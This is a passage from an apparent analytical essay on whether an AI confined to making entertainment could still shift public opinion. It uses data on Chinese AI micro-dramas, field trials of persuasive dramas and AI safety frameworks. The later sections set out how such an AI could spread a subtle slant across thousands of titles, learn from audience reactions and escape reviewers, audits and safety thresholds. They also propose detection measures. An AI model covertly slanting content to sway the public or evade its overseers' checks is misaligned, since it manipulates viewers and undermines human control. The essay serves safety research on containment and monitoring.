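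Later reports suggest a much larger share. On Hongguo, ByteDance's free drama app, four in five users now watch AI content, and viewing time for AI dramas overtook that for live-action dramas in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *红果每5个用户4个看AI内容，AI短剧上半年观看时长超真人* (2026). Hongguo is only one app, but it has about 90% of the market for short-drama apps, according to brokerage research summarised in 中财网's *AI短剧工业化爆发 红果微信成最大流量入口* (2026). Many other people watch inside the messaging app WeChat.

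This is hard to reconcile with the 4% figure for the first quarter. If total viewing was the same in both quarters, AI would have needed 96% of it in the second quarter to reach half of the six-month total. The report may mean only that AI pulled ahead at some point before July. Core plays may also leave out much of what people watch on Hongguo.

乐 and colleagues report that all ten of the most popular titles on Hongguo were live-action on 19 March, but only four were by 20 July. Producers were releasing only about 16% fewer live-action series by then, so weaker competition explains at most part of the change. Weekly plays of AI dramas on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then rose by another 18.6% in the third quarter, according to the brokerage report *传媒26Q3总结* (朱, 柴 and 赵, 2026). The 4% figure is therefore out of date, but it is unclear how far AI's share of the whole market has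 risen.

### How large is a hit?

DataEye estimates that AI dramas have an audience of at least 600 million, according to Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026). That is over 40% of China's population. But these viewers divide their time among a vast number of titles, most of which almost nobody watches.

An executive at the technology company Kunlun Tech estimated that only about 2,450, or 0.5%, of the 490,000 micro-dramas released in the first nine months of the year became hits (Zhang, 2026, *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality*). That total includes live-action series. DataEye found almost the same rate for AI and comic dramas alone, with 1,055 of the 221,900 released in the first half of the year passing 100 million plays. Fewer than 1.3% reached 50 million, which the industry regards as the break-even point.

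A hundred million plays is also a smaller audience than it sounds. If each episode counts as a separate play, a 100-episode serial reaches that total with an average of one million plays per episode.

The biggest success that Xinhua describes also looks smaller by the same calculation. *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, a series about five modern soldiers who land in medieval China, began in August 2026 and has had more than 4 billion views. A team of six makes it, including a former ride-hailing driver and a delivery worker, and the lead planner started teaching himself AI video no earlier than March 2025. Its 1,000 episodes average about 4 million views each, equal to 0.3% of China's population. The early episodes probably drew many more people, but "Mr Bates vs The Post Office" averaged about a fifth of the British population, and a typical Globo novela drew at least 60 million Brazilians.

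Viewers who watch all 1,000 episodes spend up to 33 hours with the characters, far longer than the audience of almost any trial. Probably few viewers finish. Worldwide, only 8.6% of new users of short-drama apps are still active after 30 days, according to 虎嗅网's *AI短剧产能激增但回本率不足1.3%* (2026).

With AI, productions with tiny budgets can also reach a large audience. One person without formal film training made *Guixu*, a science-fiction series of 12 eight-minute episodes, for about 200,000 yuan ($30,000). It reached 100 million views, or about 8 million per episode. Xinhua estimates that a comparable live-action production could cost up to 100 times as much.

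Viewers outside China seem harder to win over. In Yicai Global's *AI Cuts Costs in USD6 Billion Overseas Short Drama Market*, executives at YouTube and the drama platform ReelShort describe foreign audiences as less receptive to AI content. Both companies profit from AI dramas, so they have little reason to exaggerate the resistance. Still, VibeShort and StoryReel, two apps that specialise in AI dramas and launched in the first half of 2026, were among the 15 highest-earning short-drama apps abroad over the first nine months.

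### A failure in cinemas

*Sanxingdui: Future Past*, which its producers call China's first fully AI-generated cinema film, opened on 23 October 2026. In it, an archaeologist has to save a future world that AI has enslaved. The film cost more than 10 million yuan ($1.5 million) and took nearly 100 people over two years to make. Cinemas scheduled more than 10,000 screenings for the first day, but the film grossed only about $181,000 in its first four days, according to *China's First AI Feature Flops At The Chinese Box Office* (Lang, 2026).

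Takings then fell. Lang reported in *China’s First AI Feature Earns Just $253,000 In 11 Days* (2026) that the total after 11 days was $253,000, and that even the most optimistic forecast was less than a third of the budget. According to TechSpot's *China's first fully AI-generated movie flops at the box office*, the film did not earn back what its makers had paid to use AI models. Loynds reported in *China's $1.5 Million AI-Generated Movie Is A Box Office Disaster* (2026) that a reporter from the news agency AFP found four people at one screening, and that one viewer said the film "falls short" of human work.

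Stanley Rosen, a specialist in Chinese film, thinks the public accepts AI in short videos but doubts it in feature films. He said audiences would probably stay away until AI features match the quality of *Avatar* or *Nezha 2* (Ganglani, *China's first AI-generated film to get a theatrical release flops*, 2026). This is plausible, because flaws that viewers forgive in a two-minute video, such as a face that changes slightly between shots, are harder to ignore in a 100-minute film. A cinema ticket also costs money, while people can watch micro-dramas for free and stop after a few seconds.

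But with only one film, we can't separate the effect of AI from that of a weak script or poor publicity. Longer AI work has also reached a major broadcaster. Hunan TV and its streaming service began showing the AI-made series *后西游记* ("Later Journey to the West") on 31 August 2026. The analyst report *传媒互联网行业长视频3Q26* (张 and 焦, 2026) puts its cost at less than a tenth of that of ordinary 3D animation, but gives no audience figures. So we know that a large broadcaster will take the risk, but not whether viewers like the result.

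Early takings can be a poor guide to a film's eventual success. *Niu Lai*, a crude human-made animation by a director and his mother, was released the same summer and earned about $1,150 in its first ten days. Then people began sharing clips online to mock it, and crowds went to see it together. By late October it had earned nearly $10 million.

### Why hits are hard to predict

People often choose what others have already chosen, which makes popular works more popular. In real life we see only one outcome and can't tell how much of it was luck. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got round this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* by running several copies of the same market at once.

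Salganik and colleagues set up a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a site for teenagers. Visitors could listen to songs, rate them from one star to five, and download any they liked. A randomly chosen group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds", where visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the download counts started at zero.

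The choices of the group without download counts measured each song's quality, meaning how much these listeners liked it when they chose independently. If quality alone determined popularity, the same songs would have been the most popular in all eight worlds.

Seeing other people's choices made success more unequal, with the most popular songs taking a larger share of downloads in every world. It also made success less predictable, because a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between groups of people who chose independently. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs had the least predictable market shares.

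In a second experiment, the site listed songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them over a grid. The songs' success became more unequal and less predictable. Salganik and colleagues treat the ordered list as a stronger social signal, but songs at the top are also easier to find, so part of the increase may come from position alone. Recommendation systems similarly combine social signal and position by giving popular titles the most prominent places.

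A follow-up with 12,207 people, *Leading the Herd Astray*, tested whether false popularity could become real. The researchers reversed the ranking, so that the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most popular. Most songs then moved towards their false positions, but the very best ones eventually recovered.

These experiments used free songs that take minutes to hear, and left out advertising, critics and conversation between friends. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets. If so, an exceptionally good AI storyteller would probably avoid complete failure, but could not reliably make a particular story a hit at a particular time.

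### Do thousands of cheap attempts help?

A producer who can't pick the winner can still enter many times. If each title has a chance *p* of becoming a hit, and the attempts are independent, then for *n* titles

chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

At the Chinese hit rate of 0.5%, 100 titles give a 39% chance of at least one hit, and 460 titles give a 90% chance. Xu says a 100-minute AI title costs 50,000 to 100,000 yuan, so 460 would cost roughly $3.5 million to $7 million. That is two to five times the budget of *Sanxingdui: Future Past*, but a large company could easily afford it.

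The calculation is too favourable in one respect, because attempts aren't independent. If every producer makes ten times as many series, there won't be ten times as many hits. Once an AI drama succeeds, other companies copy its plot with new names and a few altered scenes. 乐 and colleagues describe how viewers then tire of the formula, fewer click or watch to the end, and the platform's algorithm recommends such titles less. The time people have for micro-dramas also grows slowly, so each new title gets a smaller share.

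One producer can still take viewers from the others, particularly by responding to the audience. The team behind *Armed into the Song Dynasty* can make 100 episodes a week and uses viewers' reactions to improve later ones. A strict form of output-only containment would keep such reactions from the AI. Its operators could still drop the failures and order more of whatever succeeded, but the AI would learn something about the audience from each order.

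Producing many series is a better way to find a popular story than to spread a particular message. If a strong message makes a series slightly less enjoyable, the hits will tend to be the ones with the weakest message. A producer could avoid this by building the same assumption into every series, much as small families appeared throughout Brazil's novelas. It would then hardly matter which ones succeeded. A system that made a tenth of China's AI dramas, all with the same slant, might reach a good part of those 600 million viewers even if none of its dramas became famous.

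### Who decides what people see?

Most viewers find micro-dramas through app recommendations rather than searches. Apps track whether people keep watching a drama and use that to determine how many others are shown it. A few companies control most of these recommendations in China. ByteDance's Douyin group of apps accounted for 40.6% of all time spent on apps in October 2026, according to 中财网's *AI短剧重塑流量格局 抖音系时长占比升至40.6%* (2026). ByteDance also owns Seedance, a video model that about 95% of short-drama producers use, according to an estimate Xu cites. It therefore earns money from the production of AI dramas, even if nobody watches them.

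The Chinese state, however, favors live-action series, which get help with funding, awards and placement in recommendations. In November, an official summed up the policy as "support live-action dramas and regulate AI ones", in Xu's translation. At the Beijing conference that Zhang covered, Fu Mingdong, deputy head of the regulator's research academy, argued that algorithms should not simply maximize clicks, because deciding which content gets traffic is a form of guidance.

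Producers of AI dramas also face growing restrictions. They have had to file their series with the authorities since April 2026. Since 1 September their dramas have had to carry an AI label, which may also weaken a story's effect on those who do watch. Chen (2026) reports in *China’s micro-drama users surpass 800 million as market tops 100 billion yuan* that platforms must check that producers had permission to use people's faces and voices, and vet each series at every stage. In November the regulator began a two-month campaign against shoddy, vulgar and formulaic micro-dramas.

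By mid-September, platforms had removed 68,000 titles for breaking the rules, equal to 16% of everything released up to August. AI had made more than 90% of the removed titles, but by the official count it had also made more than 90% of all releases, so AI-made titles were not clearly more likely to be removed. Some presumably found an audience before platforms removed them.

Officials now want a person to review every title before release. At 1,800 titles a day and 100 minutes each, that is 3,000 hours of viewing a day, or eight-hour shifts for about 375 people. Companies of this size can afford that. But reviewers who judge one series at a time will notice an obscene scene or a face used without permission much more easily than a subtle slant across hundreds of titles.

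An AI that could only make entertainment could not buy advertising, adjust an algorithm or approve its own releases, so its reach would depend heavily on what platforms and officials chose to promote. If they wanted people to see its stories, they could give it something close to Globo's former dominance of evening television in Brazil.

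## How large a shift do these findings add up to?

A story moves a population only if people watch it, if it changes what they think, and if the change lasts. Multiplying these quantities gives a rough estimate of the average shift across everyone, including people who never watch:

average shift in SD = reach × effect on a viewer in SD × share of the effect that lasts

If a fifth of a country watches a series that shifts its viewers' beliefs by an average of 0.1 SD, and half of that shift lasts, the country's average belief shifts by 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01 SD. We can then convert this into percentage points using a bell curve.

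### Three cases

The cases in the table are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range of conditions, not forecasts. In each case, half the public already supports the issue.

| Case | Reach | Effect on a viewer | Share that lasts | Average shift | Gain in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded market | 20% | 0.112 SD | half | 0.011 SD | just under 0.5 points |
| Dominant network | 70% | 0.15 SD | all | 0.105 SD | 4 points |
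| Near-total reach, exceptional stories | 90% | 0.336 SD | all | 0.30 SD | 12 points |

For a view that only a tenth of people hold, the gains would be about 0.2, 2 and 6 points.

The estimate for a crowded market already uses a hit's audience, since "Mr Bates vs The Post Office" drew an average audience of about a fifth of the British population. The biggest AI-made micro-drama described earlier averages 0.3% of China's population per episode. With that reach, the gain would be about 70 people in every million.

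The effect of 0.112 SD is the average from field trials of dramas. The assumption that half of it lasts is a judgement, because the evidence on fading varies widely. Health dramas kept about 70% of their effect at follow-up, but the AI conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues tested kept only about 40% after a month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* followed up 2,782 people five to ten months after they had talked to an AI or a human persuader. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If stories fade as fast as those conversations, the crowded-market gain will be little more than a tenth of a point within a year.

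But halving the field average may count some of the fading twice. Many field trials questioned people weeks or months after the drama, so the 0.112 SD average already reflects some fading.

In the dominant-network case, people watch similar stories all year, as Brazilians did with Globo's novelas, and new episodes renew the effect as it fades. If each year's viewing adds 0.112 SD and a quarter of the existing effect survives into the next year, the total levels off at 0.112 / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.15 SD.

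Evidence from Brazil suggests that the shift assumed in the dominant-network case may be too large for major decisions. The arrival of the Globo network changed a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by about 0.03 SD, equivalent to a little over one percentage point on an evenly divided question. The assumed shift is more than three times as large, which is more believable for an opinion on an unfamiliar subject than for family size or party loyalty.

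The third case triples the usual field effect to 0.336 SD, which is only slightly above the average for laboratory trials. It therefore assumes that people at home respond about as strongly as participants in a laboratory.

At least one human-made drama has had an effect of this size on one outcome. *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change* (Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco-Olvera, 2019) reports the Nigerian trial of *Shuga*, the television drama about HIV. Eight months later, young people who had seen it were about twice as likely to get an HIV test as those who had seen an unrelated series, an increase of 3.1 percentage points. On the bell-curve conversion, that is about 0.33 SD. But the drama did not increase condom use. For the third case to happen, a producer would have to match *Shuga*'s best result on an issue it chose, across almost an entire country, and keep the effect from fading.

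### Which input matters most?

The average shift in the third case is 27 times as large as in the crowded market. Reach accounts for a factor of 4.5, the effect on each viewer for a factor of 3, and persistence for a factor of 2. The next table starts from the crowded market and changes one input at a time.

| Change to the crowded-market case | Gain in support |
|---|---|
| No change | just under 0.5 points |
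| All of the effect lasts | 0.9 points |
| Effect on a viewer triples | 1.3 points |
| Reach rises from 20% to 90% | 2.0 points |

Outside these cases, reach varies even more. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) points out that popular online content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. A very popular message will therefore usually change more beliefs overall than a more persuasive one that reaches a typical audience.

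But reach is also the easiest input to measure, because platforms count their viewers. The effect on each viewer is much less certain. Rahmani and colleagues give a 95% interval of −0.080 to 0.303 SD for field trials. Using the two ends of that interval, the crowded-market result ranges from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 1.2. If the effects assumed in the other cases are proportionally as uncertain, the dominant network's result ranges from −3 to 11 points, and the third case's from −9 to 29.

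The negative figures would mean that dramas usually drive viewers away from their message, which is unlikely because the average across all trials is clearly above zero. A gain close to zero is harder to rule out. If ordinary viewing at home does not change beliefs about an issue, showing the series to 90% of the country will not change them either.

### Do viewers pass the message on?

The formula assumes that people who don't watch are unaffected. If viewers persuade their friends and relatives, the true shift will be larger, perhaps much larger when the audience is small.

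The best test comes from the Ugandan film festivals, where short dramas shown during the intermissions dealt with violence against women, absent teachers and the stigma of abortion. In *A Placebo Design to Detect Spillovers from an Education-Entertainment Experiment in Uganda*, Wilke, Green and Cooper (2019) surveyed 7,965 people near the video halls, whether or not they had attended. About 19% had seen at least one film, and another 41% had friends or family who had.

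Viewers moved towards the dramas' messages by 4.0 to 5.6 points on four measures. Estimates for their friends and relatives ranged from −0.2 to 1.0 points, and none was statistically significant. For non-viewers as a whole, every estimate was within 0.3 points of zero. The villages were close-knit and had little locally made film to talk about, so word of the dramas should have spread easily.

The Ugandan results make strong person-to-person persuasion unlikely, but small spillovers could still matter because there were more than four non-viewers for every viewer. On willingness to act against teacher absenteeism, an effect of up to about 1.5 points on non-viewers is within the margin of error. An effect of that size would add more to the village average than the viewers' own 4-point shift did.

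The Nigerian trial supports the same conclusion. Banerjee and colleagues found that friends of *Shuga* viewers who had not been to a screening knew slightly more about HIV, but their attitudes and behaviour had not changed. Neither letting viewers bring friends nor showing them what other viewers thought made the drama clearly more effective. This counts against the idea, suggested by the small Mexican study, that people respond more when they know others have heard the same story. But sex and HIV testing are private, and shared viewing may have more effect on behaviour that neighbours can see.

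A national hit can also spread through the news, as "Mr Bates" did. Neither trial tested this, and for a very popular series, news coverage may matter more than conversation.

### Rivals, repetition and close votes

Rival stories can cancel part or all of a shift. An equally persuasive series for the opposite side that reached half as many people would cut the crowded-market gain to about a quarter of a point. Wilke and colleagues note that rural Ugandans rarely encountered opposing messages in the media, unlike audiences in richer countries. Results from such places may therefore overstate the shift to expect in a market where hundreds of series compete.

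Oschatz and Marker describe a theory in which the effects of new messages cover those of older ones. If that theory is right, even romances and crime dramas with no message about the issue would help a political story's effect fade.

Repetition works in the other direction. The calculation for the dominant network can be written more generally. If each year's viewing adds an effect *e*, and a share *r* of the existing effect survives into the next year, then

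long-run effect = *e* / (1 − *r*)

With *e* at 0.112 SD, the long-run effect is 0.13 SD if 14% of the effect lasts from one year to the next, and 0.22 SD if half does. If 90% lasted, the long-run effect would be 1.12 SD, enough to raise support among viewers from 50% to 87%. No effect found in the evidence on entertainment is close to that large, so either most of each year's effect fades or later years add less than the first.

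Experiments disagree about how much later exposures add. In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang showed undecided American voters similarly biased content several times on simulations of Google search, X and the Alexa voice assistant, and report that opinions shifted further with more exposures. But undecided voters are presumably easier to move than most people, and a search page is very different from a drama. The five-month experiment with online creators showed little sign of build-up.

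Repeating a message can also reduce support for it. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. Those who trusted scientific authority found the messages easier to follow over time and became more supportive of climate policy, while those who distrusted it found them more tiring and became less supportive. Entertainment may tire people less than public-information messages, since viewers enjoy it and can stop watching when they don't, but it reaches fewer people when they stop.

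A small average shift can have large consequences when a decision depends on a majority. A referendum heading for defeat by 49.8% to 50.2% would pass if 0.45% of voters changed sides. In most votes the margin is wider, and the same shift would not change the result. A producer also can't know years ahead which votes will be close, and party loyalties are among the hardest views to move. A producer who spread modest effects over many issues and countries would eventually change some outcomes, but would have little control over which ones.

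### How much better than people could an AI be?

The findings so far rely on stories by human writers, or on AI stories of about the same quality. The hardest input to estimate is how far a much more capable AI's stories could exceed these. No experiment has tested this for fiction, so the arguments rely on comparisons with other skills.

An AI might have a large advantage over human storytellers, partly because it could get more practice. A film director may finish twenty films in a career and rarely learns how any of them changed the audience's beliefs. An AI could write thousands of versions of a scene, and if it could observe how they changed viewers' beliefs, it would learn from more viewers than any human storyteller has. It might also make a separate version for each group. The climate experiment suggests this could help, because the same messages attracted some people and repelled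 others.

AI has also overtaken people in other skills, including board games and, more recently, persuasive conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that AI models moved opinions on British policy issues by 13.9 points on average. Champion debaters moved them by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after coaching that included practice against the AI. None of the 275 human persuaders appeared to be as good as the AI. The AI's effect on donations to Save the Children was about three times that of professional fundraisers.

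The AI beat the best group of human persuaders by about four points, though individuals within each group typically differed by less than a point. These results undermine one common argument that persuasion can't improve much, which is that the best human persuaders are only a little better than ordinary ones.

But the AI's advantage seems to come from giving many facts in long, almost instant replies, which a film can't do. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. If an AI's stories still beat human ones by the same factor of 1.4, the dominant network's gain would rise from about 4 points to 6.

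Practice may also be harder to get than the comparison with games suggests. In *slightly super persuasion will do*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor expects superhuman persuasion to come long after superhuman mathematics, because a program can check a proof quickly but feedback on persuasion is slow. The contributor is unsure, though, because language models already argue well and training seems able to improve them. Feedback on whether a series had persuaded its audience would take even longer to arrive.

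Making separate versions of a story for each group would probably also add little. Tailoring had only a small effect in the experiments with AI conversations, and viewers who discussed the story might discover that they had seen different endings.

A more basic objection is that audiences themselves limit how far their beliefs can be shifted. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than commonly thought. Humans depend on information from others, so they evolved to check it by comparing claims with what they already believe and considering whether the speaker is competent and honest. On his account, propagandists and demagogues succeed mainly by telling people what they are already inclined to think. People do accept some false ideas, but often don't act on them.

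Much of the evidence on entertainment fits this view. Rwandan listeners rejected lessons that conflicted with their own experience, and Chinese videos increased anger at foreigners without improving opinions of the government. Even *Shuga* fits, because its advice about HIV tests was true and useful to the people who followed it.

One reply is that viewers can be vigilant only about claims they notice. A viewer can question a politician's claim about crime, but may not notice that every city in a year's worth of dramas is dangerous. In experiments, readers also accepted some false facts from fiction, even after a warning. But those shifts were small, and people may drop a belief they formed without much thought when their experience contradicts it. Vigilance therefore probably limits an AI most when the AI promotes something that viewers can check or that would leave them much worse off,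 and least when it describes places and people they will never see.

Limited attention is another obstacle. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect that most people will still consume little political news even when AI is everywhere, and that lasting change in public opinion will remain difficult. Entertainment partly avoids the first problem, because people who ignore politics still watch dramas. But lasting change would still be difficult, and people have limited time to watch, however good the stories are.

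Research on the wording of messages gives a more direct but limited idea of how much skill can add. O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story or whether to present both sides. The typical difference between two options was a correlation of about 0.10, or roughly 0.2 SD. They consider this small, but it is nearly twice the average effect of a drama in field trials. If an AI could make several such choices correctly and the gains added up outside the laboratory, its stories might be several times as persuasive as ordinary ones, though nobody has shown that the gains do add up.

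Together, these arguments make it likely that an AI would have a modest advantage over the best human storytellers. A threefold increase over the usual field effect is possible, but expecting one would require better evidence, and a tenfold increase would be unlike anything researchers have measured. With the limited audience available in the crowded market, even a tenfold increase would raise the gain to only about 4.5 points, roughly what the dominant network achieves with stories of nearly ordinary persuasiveness. Persuasiveness and reach could also reinforce each other, since an AI that understood audiences that well might attract far more than a fifth of the public.

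## What does this mean for an AI allowed to produce only entertainment?

The Omega team in Tegmark's story chose animated series because a film can't run code on anyone's computer. That is sound protection against an escaping program, but films and series can also change what viewers think, and sometimes how they vote or how many children they have. An entertainment-only rule is therefore safe only if those changes stay small or somebody notices them in time to respond.

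### Why entertainment may not be harmless

The rule limits the AI to entertainment but doesn't restrict the content. A series can promote any view on any subject without stating it openly. Globo's novelas, for example, probably reduced births without discussing family planning.

An oracle AI deals with only a handful of people, but the operators of an entertainment AI want as many people as possible to see its output, because that is how it earns money. If a series does well, they order more of it and platforms recommend it more widely. A slant reduces earnings only if it makes the series less enjoyable, so the operators can't tell from a series' commercial success whether it is slanted.

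Some of the opinions that matter most for AI safety may also be fairly easy to change. Many people probably have no firm view on how much freedom AI systems should have, and opinions on unfamiliar issues seem easier to influence than party loyalties. Years of fiction with likeable AIs might therefore change more minds on that question than the same amount of fiction could change about a presidential candidate.

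### Why the danger may still be small

Defenders of the rule can point out that entertainment works slowly. By the previous section's estimates, a hit in a crowded market moves an evenly divided public by just under half a percentage point. A film is also public, so critics can watch it and object, which they can't do with a private conversation between a chatbot and a voter. Rival producers can tell the opposite story. People also approve every release, so they can stop the releases at any time.

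Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models, relies on similar reasoning. For a highly manipulative model, it recommends the lowest of its three levels of protection against theft. It explains that the harm would come relatively slowly and that society could defend itself against large-scale misuse.

Each of these defences can fail. Slow effects leave time to respond only if someone is measuring them, and economists estimated the effect of Globo's novelas on births about four decades after the network began broadcasting. Critics can discuss a famous film, but nobody can follow 1,800 new micro-dramas a day. Rivals offset a slant only if their stories lean in different directions, and hundreds of competing studios could all have the same slant if they use the same AI to write their scripts. Most Chinese short-drama producers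 already use the same video model, though people still choose the stories.

The AI's share of the audience probably matters most. An AI that makes a few per cent of what people watch, alongside many independent producers, is unlikely to change national opinion much. One that supplies most of a country's drama for years is much closer to the dominant network in the previous section, where the gain was about 4 points.

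The gain in a crowded market could change the result of only a very close referendum, but the dominant network's gain could turn a 54% to 46% defeat into a win. Few governments would call a product harmless if it could do that, even if its maker couldn't choose which votes to change.

How long the effects last also matters. Suppose operators try the rule for a year and measure public opinion at the end. If a quarter of each year's effect survives into the next, the first year produces three quarters of the long-run shift, so a one-year test is informative. If 90% survives, the first year produces only a tenth of the long-run shift, so finding little change would be weak evidence that the eventual shift will be small.

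### What a reviewer can see

A reviewer of one film can notice a hero's speech in favour of a policy and ask for it to be cut. A faint slant is much harder to see. Suppose half of the business owners in ordinary dramas are villains, and an AI raises the share to 53%. Each series will look normal, because many human writers also create villainous business owners.

The slant becomes visible when auditors count characters across the whole catalogue. If *p* is the usual share of villains and *n* is the number of business owners counted, then

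standard error of the share = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 100 characters, the standard error is 5 points, so an audit could not reliably distinguish a 3-point slant from chance. With about 2,200 characters, the standard error is 1.1 points, and the audit would detect the slant about four times in five. A producer with 460 series and five business owners in each would supply enough characters. Auditors would need nearly 20,000 characters to detect a one-point slant.

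Researchers have done this kind of counting by hand. La Ferrara and colleagues recorded the number of children of leading characters in 115 novelas, and Gerbner's group counted victims of violence. Language models could now do much of this counting, although auditors would be wise not to use the model that wrote the stories. An obvious thing to count is how often fictional AIs turn out to be trustworthy.

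Choosing what to compare the stories with is harder than counting their features. Real life is a poor standard, since crime dramas need more murders than any real town has. Other producers' stories in the same genre are better, but if those producers use the same AI, both sets will have the same slant. Auditors who check a thousand features will find about 50 that look slanted by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so they need to repeat each finding on new titles. Even a real slant doesn't prove a motive. For example, the families in Globo's telenovelas were small partly because large ones would have crowded the plot.

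Counting also cannot establish how a slant affects viewers. Google DeepMind researchers faced a similar problem with conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion about public policy, finance or health, then either talked with the model or read one-sided information cards. In some conversations, the model was told to use manipulative tactics. In others, it had only a hidden goal and was told not to deceive. Participants then gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, in some tasks with money.

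How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. If the same is true of fiction, a catalogue with an obvious slant might have little effect, while one that passes an audit might have more.

### Testing stories on audiences

A randomised trial before release would measure the effect directly. One group would watch the new series and another would watch something unrelated by a different producer. Weeks later, interviewers would ask both groups about their views in what looks like a separate opinion poll, as researchers did in Uganda. The number of people required rises steeply as the effect gets smaller. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations,

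people in each group ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

| True effect on viewers | People needed in total |
|---|---|
| 0.236 SD (average story across all trials) | about 560 |
| 0.112 SD (average in field trials) | about 2,500 |
| 0.03 SD (Globo's effect on yearly births) | about 35,000 |

A large studio could afford to test its biggest films this way, but it could not test thousands of cheap series for effects as small as Globo's, which can still matter when they recur every year. A more useful trial would give one group several months of a single producer's output and another group a mixture from other producers. The five-month experiment with online creators, which had 4,716 participants, shows that this is feasible.

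Trials can still miss the belief that changed, because interviewers can ask about only so many subjects. A catalogue audit would help by showing where the stories differ from other fiction. The results may also hold only in the country where the trial took place. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between their three countries. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that the model's success on one subject did not predict its success on another. It was least effective on health.

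Audience trials carry their own risk because they record which stories changed which beliefs, and an AI would need that information to become more persuasive. Operators who run such trials would therefore have to keep the results from the AI.

### Market shares and labels

A cap on market share would limit the damage from a slant that nobody detects. If the dominant network reached 10% of the country instead of 70%, its gain would fall from 4 points to about 0.6. But regulators usually measure market share by sales or viewing time. A producer with a tenth of all viewing time might still reach nearly everyone for a few minutes a day, and the effects of that repeated exposure might add up. A cap would also have to apply to the combined share of all studios that use the same AI.

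Labels at least make AI entertainment easier to identify. The European Union has required clear labels and machine-readable marks on AI-made images, video and audio since 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The marks may be more useful to auditors than the labels are to viewers. If the marks also identified the model, auditors could collect everything one AI had made, whichever company released it.

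### Would a warning help?

Warning people that an AI may be trying to persuade them seems to help protect them from persuasion in conversation. Orchinik and Rand tested this in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, where 3,208 Americans talked with an AI that tried to change their minds about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. Some participants first read that such models can be "prompted" to persuade and may emphasise one side of an issue.

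The warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 60%. It did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general. In one of the two experiments, some participants also learned which side the AI would argue for, but this gave no clear extra protection.

The figure of 48% is less certain than its interval suggests. On a 100-point scale, the warning reduced the average shift by about 2 points, which is only a quarter of the 8.4-point average shift among people who got no warning. The two results differ because the averages weight the topics differently. However, some of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion, because the AI usually argued against people's first answers, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again.

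If a warning also halved the effect of entertainment, the dominant network's gain would fall to about 2 points. That may be too optimistic. Participants in the experiments read the warning just before one conversation on a known subject, whereas someone following a series would see it before every episode and might soon ignore it. Earlier experiments with warnings about stories had mixed results. Producers could test the warning by adding a third group to an audience trial and showing that group the same series with the warning.

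### The AI's aims and the owner's

A slant could come from the AI's own goals, from its owner's instructions, or from neither. A model that learned from popular fiction may repeat the patterns in that fiction, and a studio that copies its own hits may exaggerate those patterns. The effect on viewers is the same whatever the source, but each source requires different safeguards.

If the AI is pursuing a goal its owner doesn't share, the owner's reviewers have good reason to look for a slant and the power to stop the releases. But they watch far more of the AI's output than ordinary viewers do, so if long exposure changes beliefs, it may change theirs first. The owner could replace reviewers regularly and compare their opinions with those of similar people who haven't seen the AI's output.

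If the AI's owner wants its stories slanted, internal review gives no protection, because the reviewers work for the owner. Only outsiders with access to the whole catalogue could find and publicise the slant. An entertainment-only rule restrains the AI, but it also gives the owner a supply of cheap, popular stories. With current technology, owners slanting stories seems a more immediate danger than the AI doing so itself, because people still choose most of what AI dramas are about, and many governments and campaigners already use entertainment to influence opinion.

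### How safety frameworks treat persuasion

AI companies and regulators have written rules for dangerous persuasion, mostly with chatbots in mind. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025, and the April 2026 revision still calls it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations "over the course of interactions with the model", and severe harm is likely to result. King describes this as direct interaction between people and AI, but someone watching a film isn't interacting with the model that wrote it.

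The framework also classes manipulation as misuse, meaning harm by people who exploit a model. A separate threshold covers models that might themselves undermine human control by getting around oversight. An AI that shifted public opinion through films its owners had willingly approved would not fit well under either. The framework does not require the company to reduce misuse risks to an acceptable level for models it uses only internally, so the manipulation rules could fail to cover a model that stays inside the company while its films are released to the public. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, adds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

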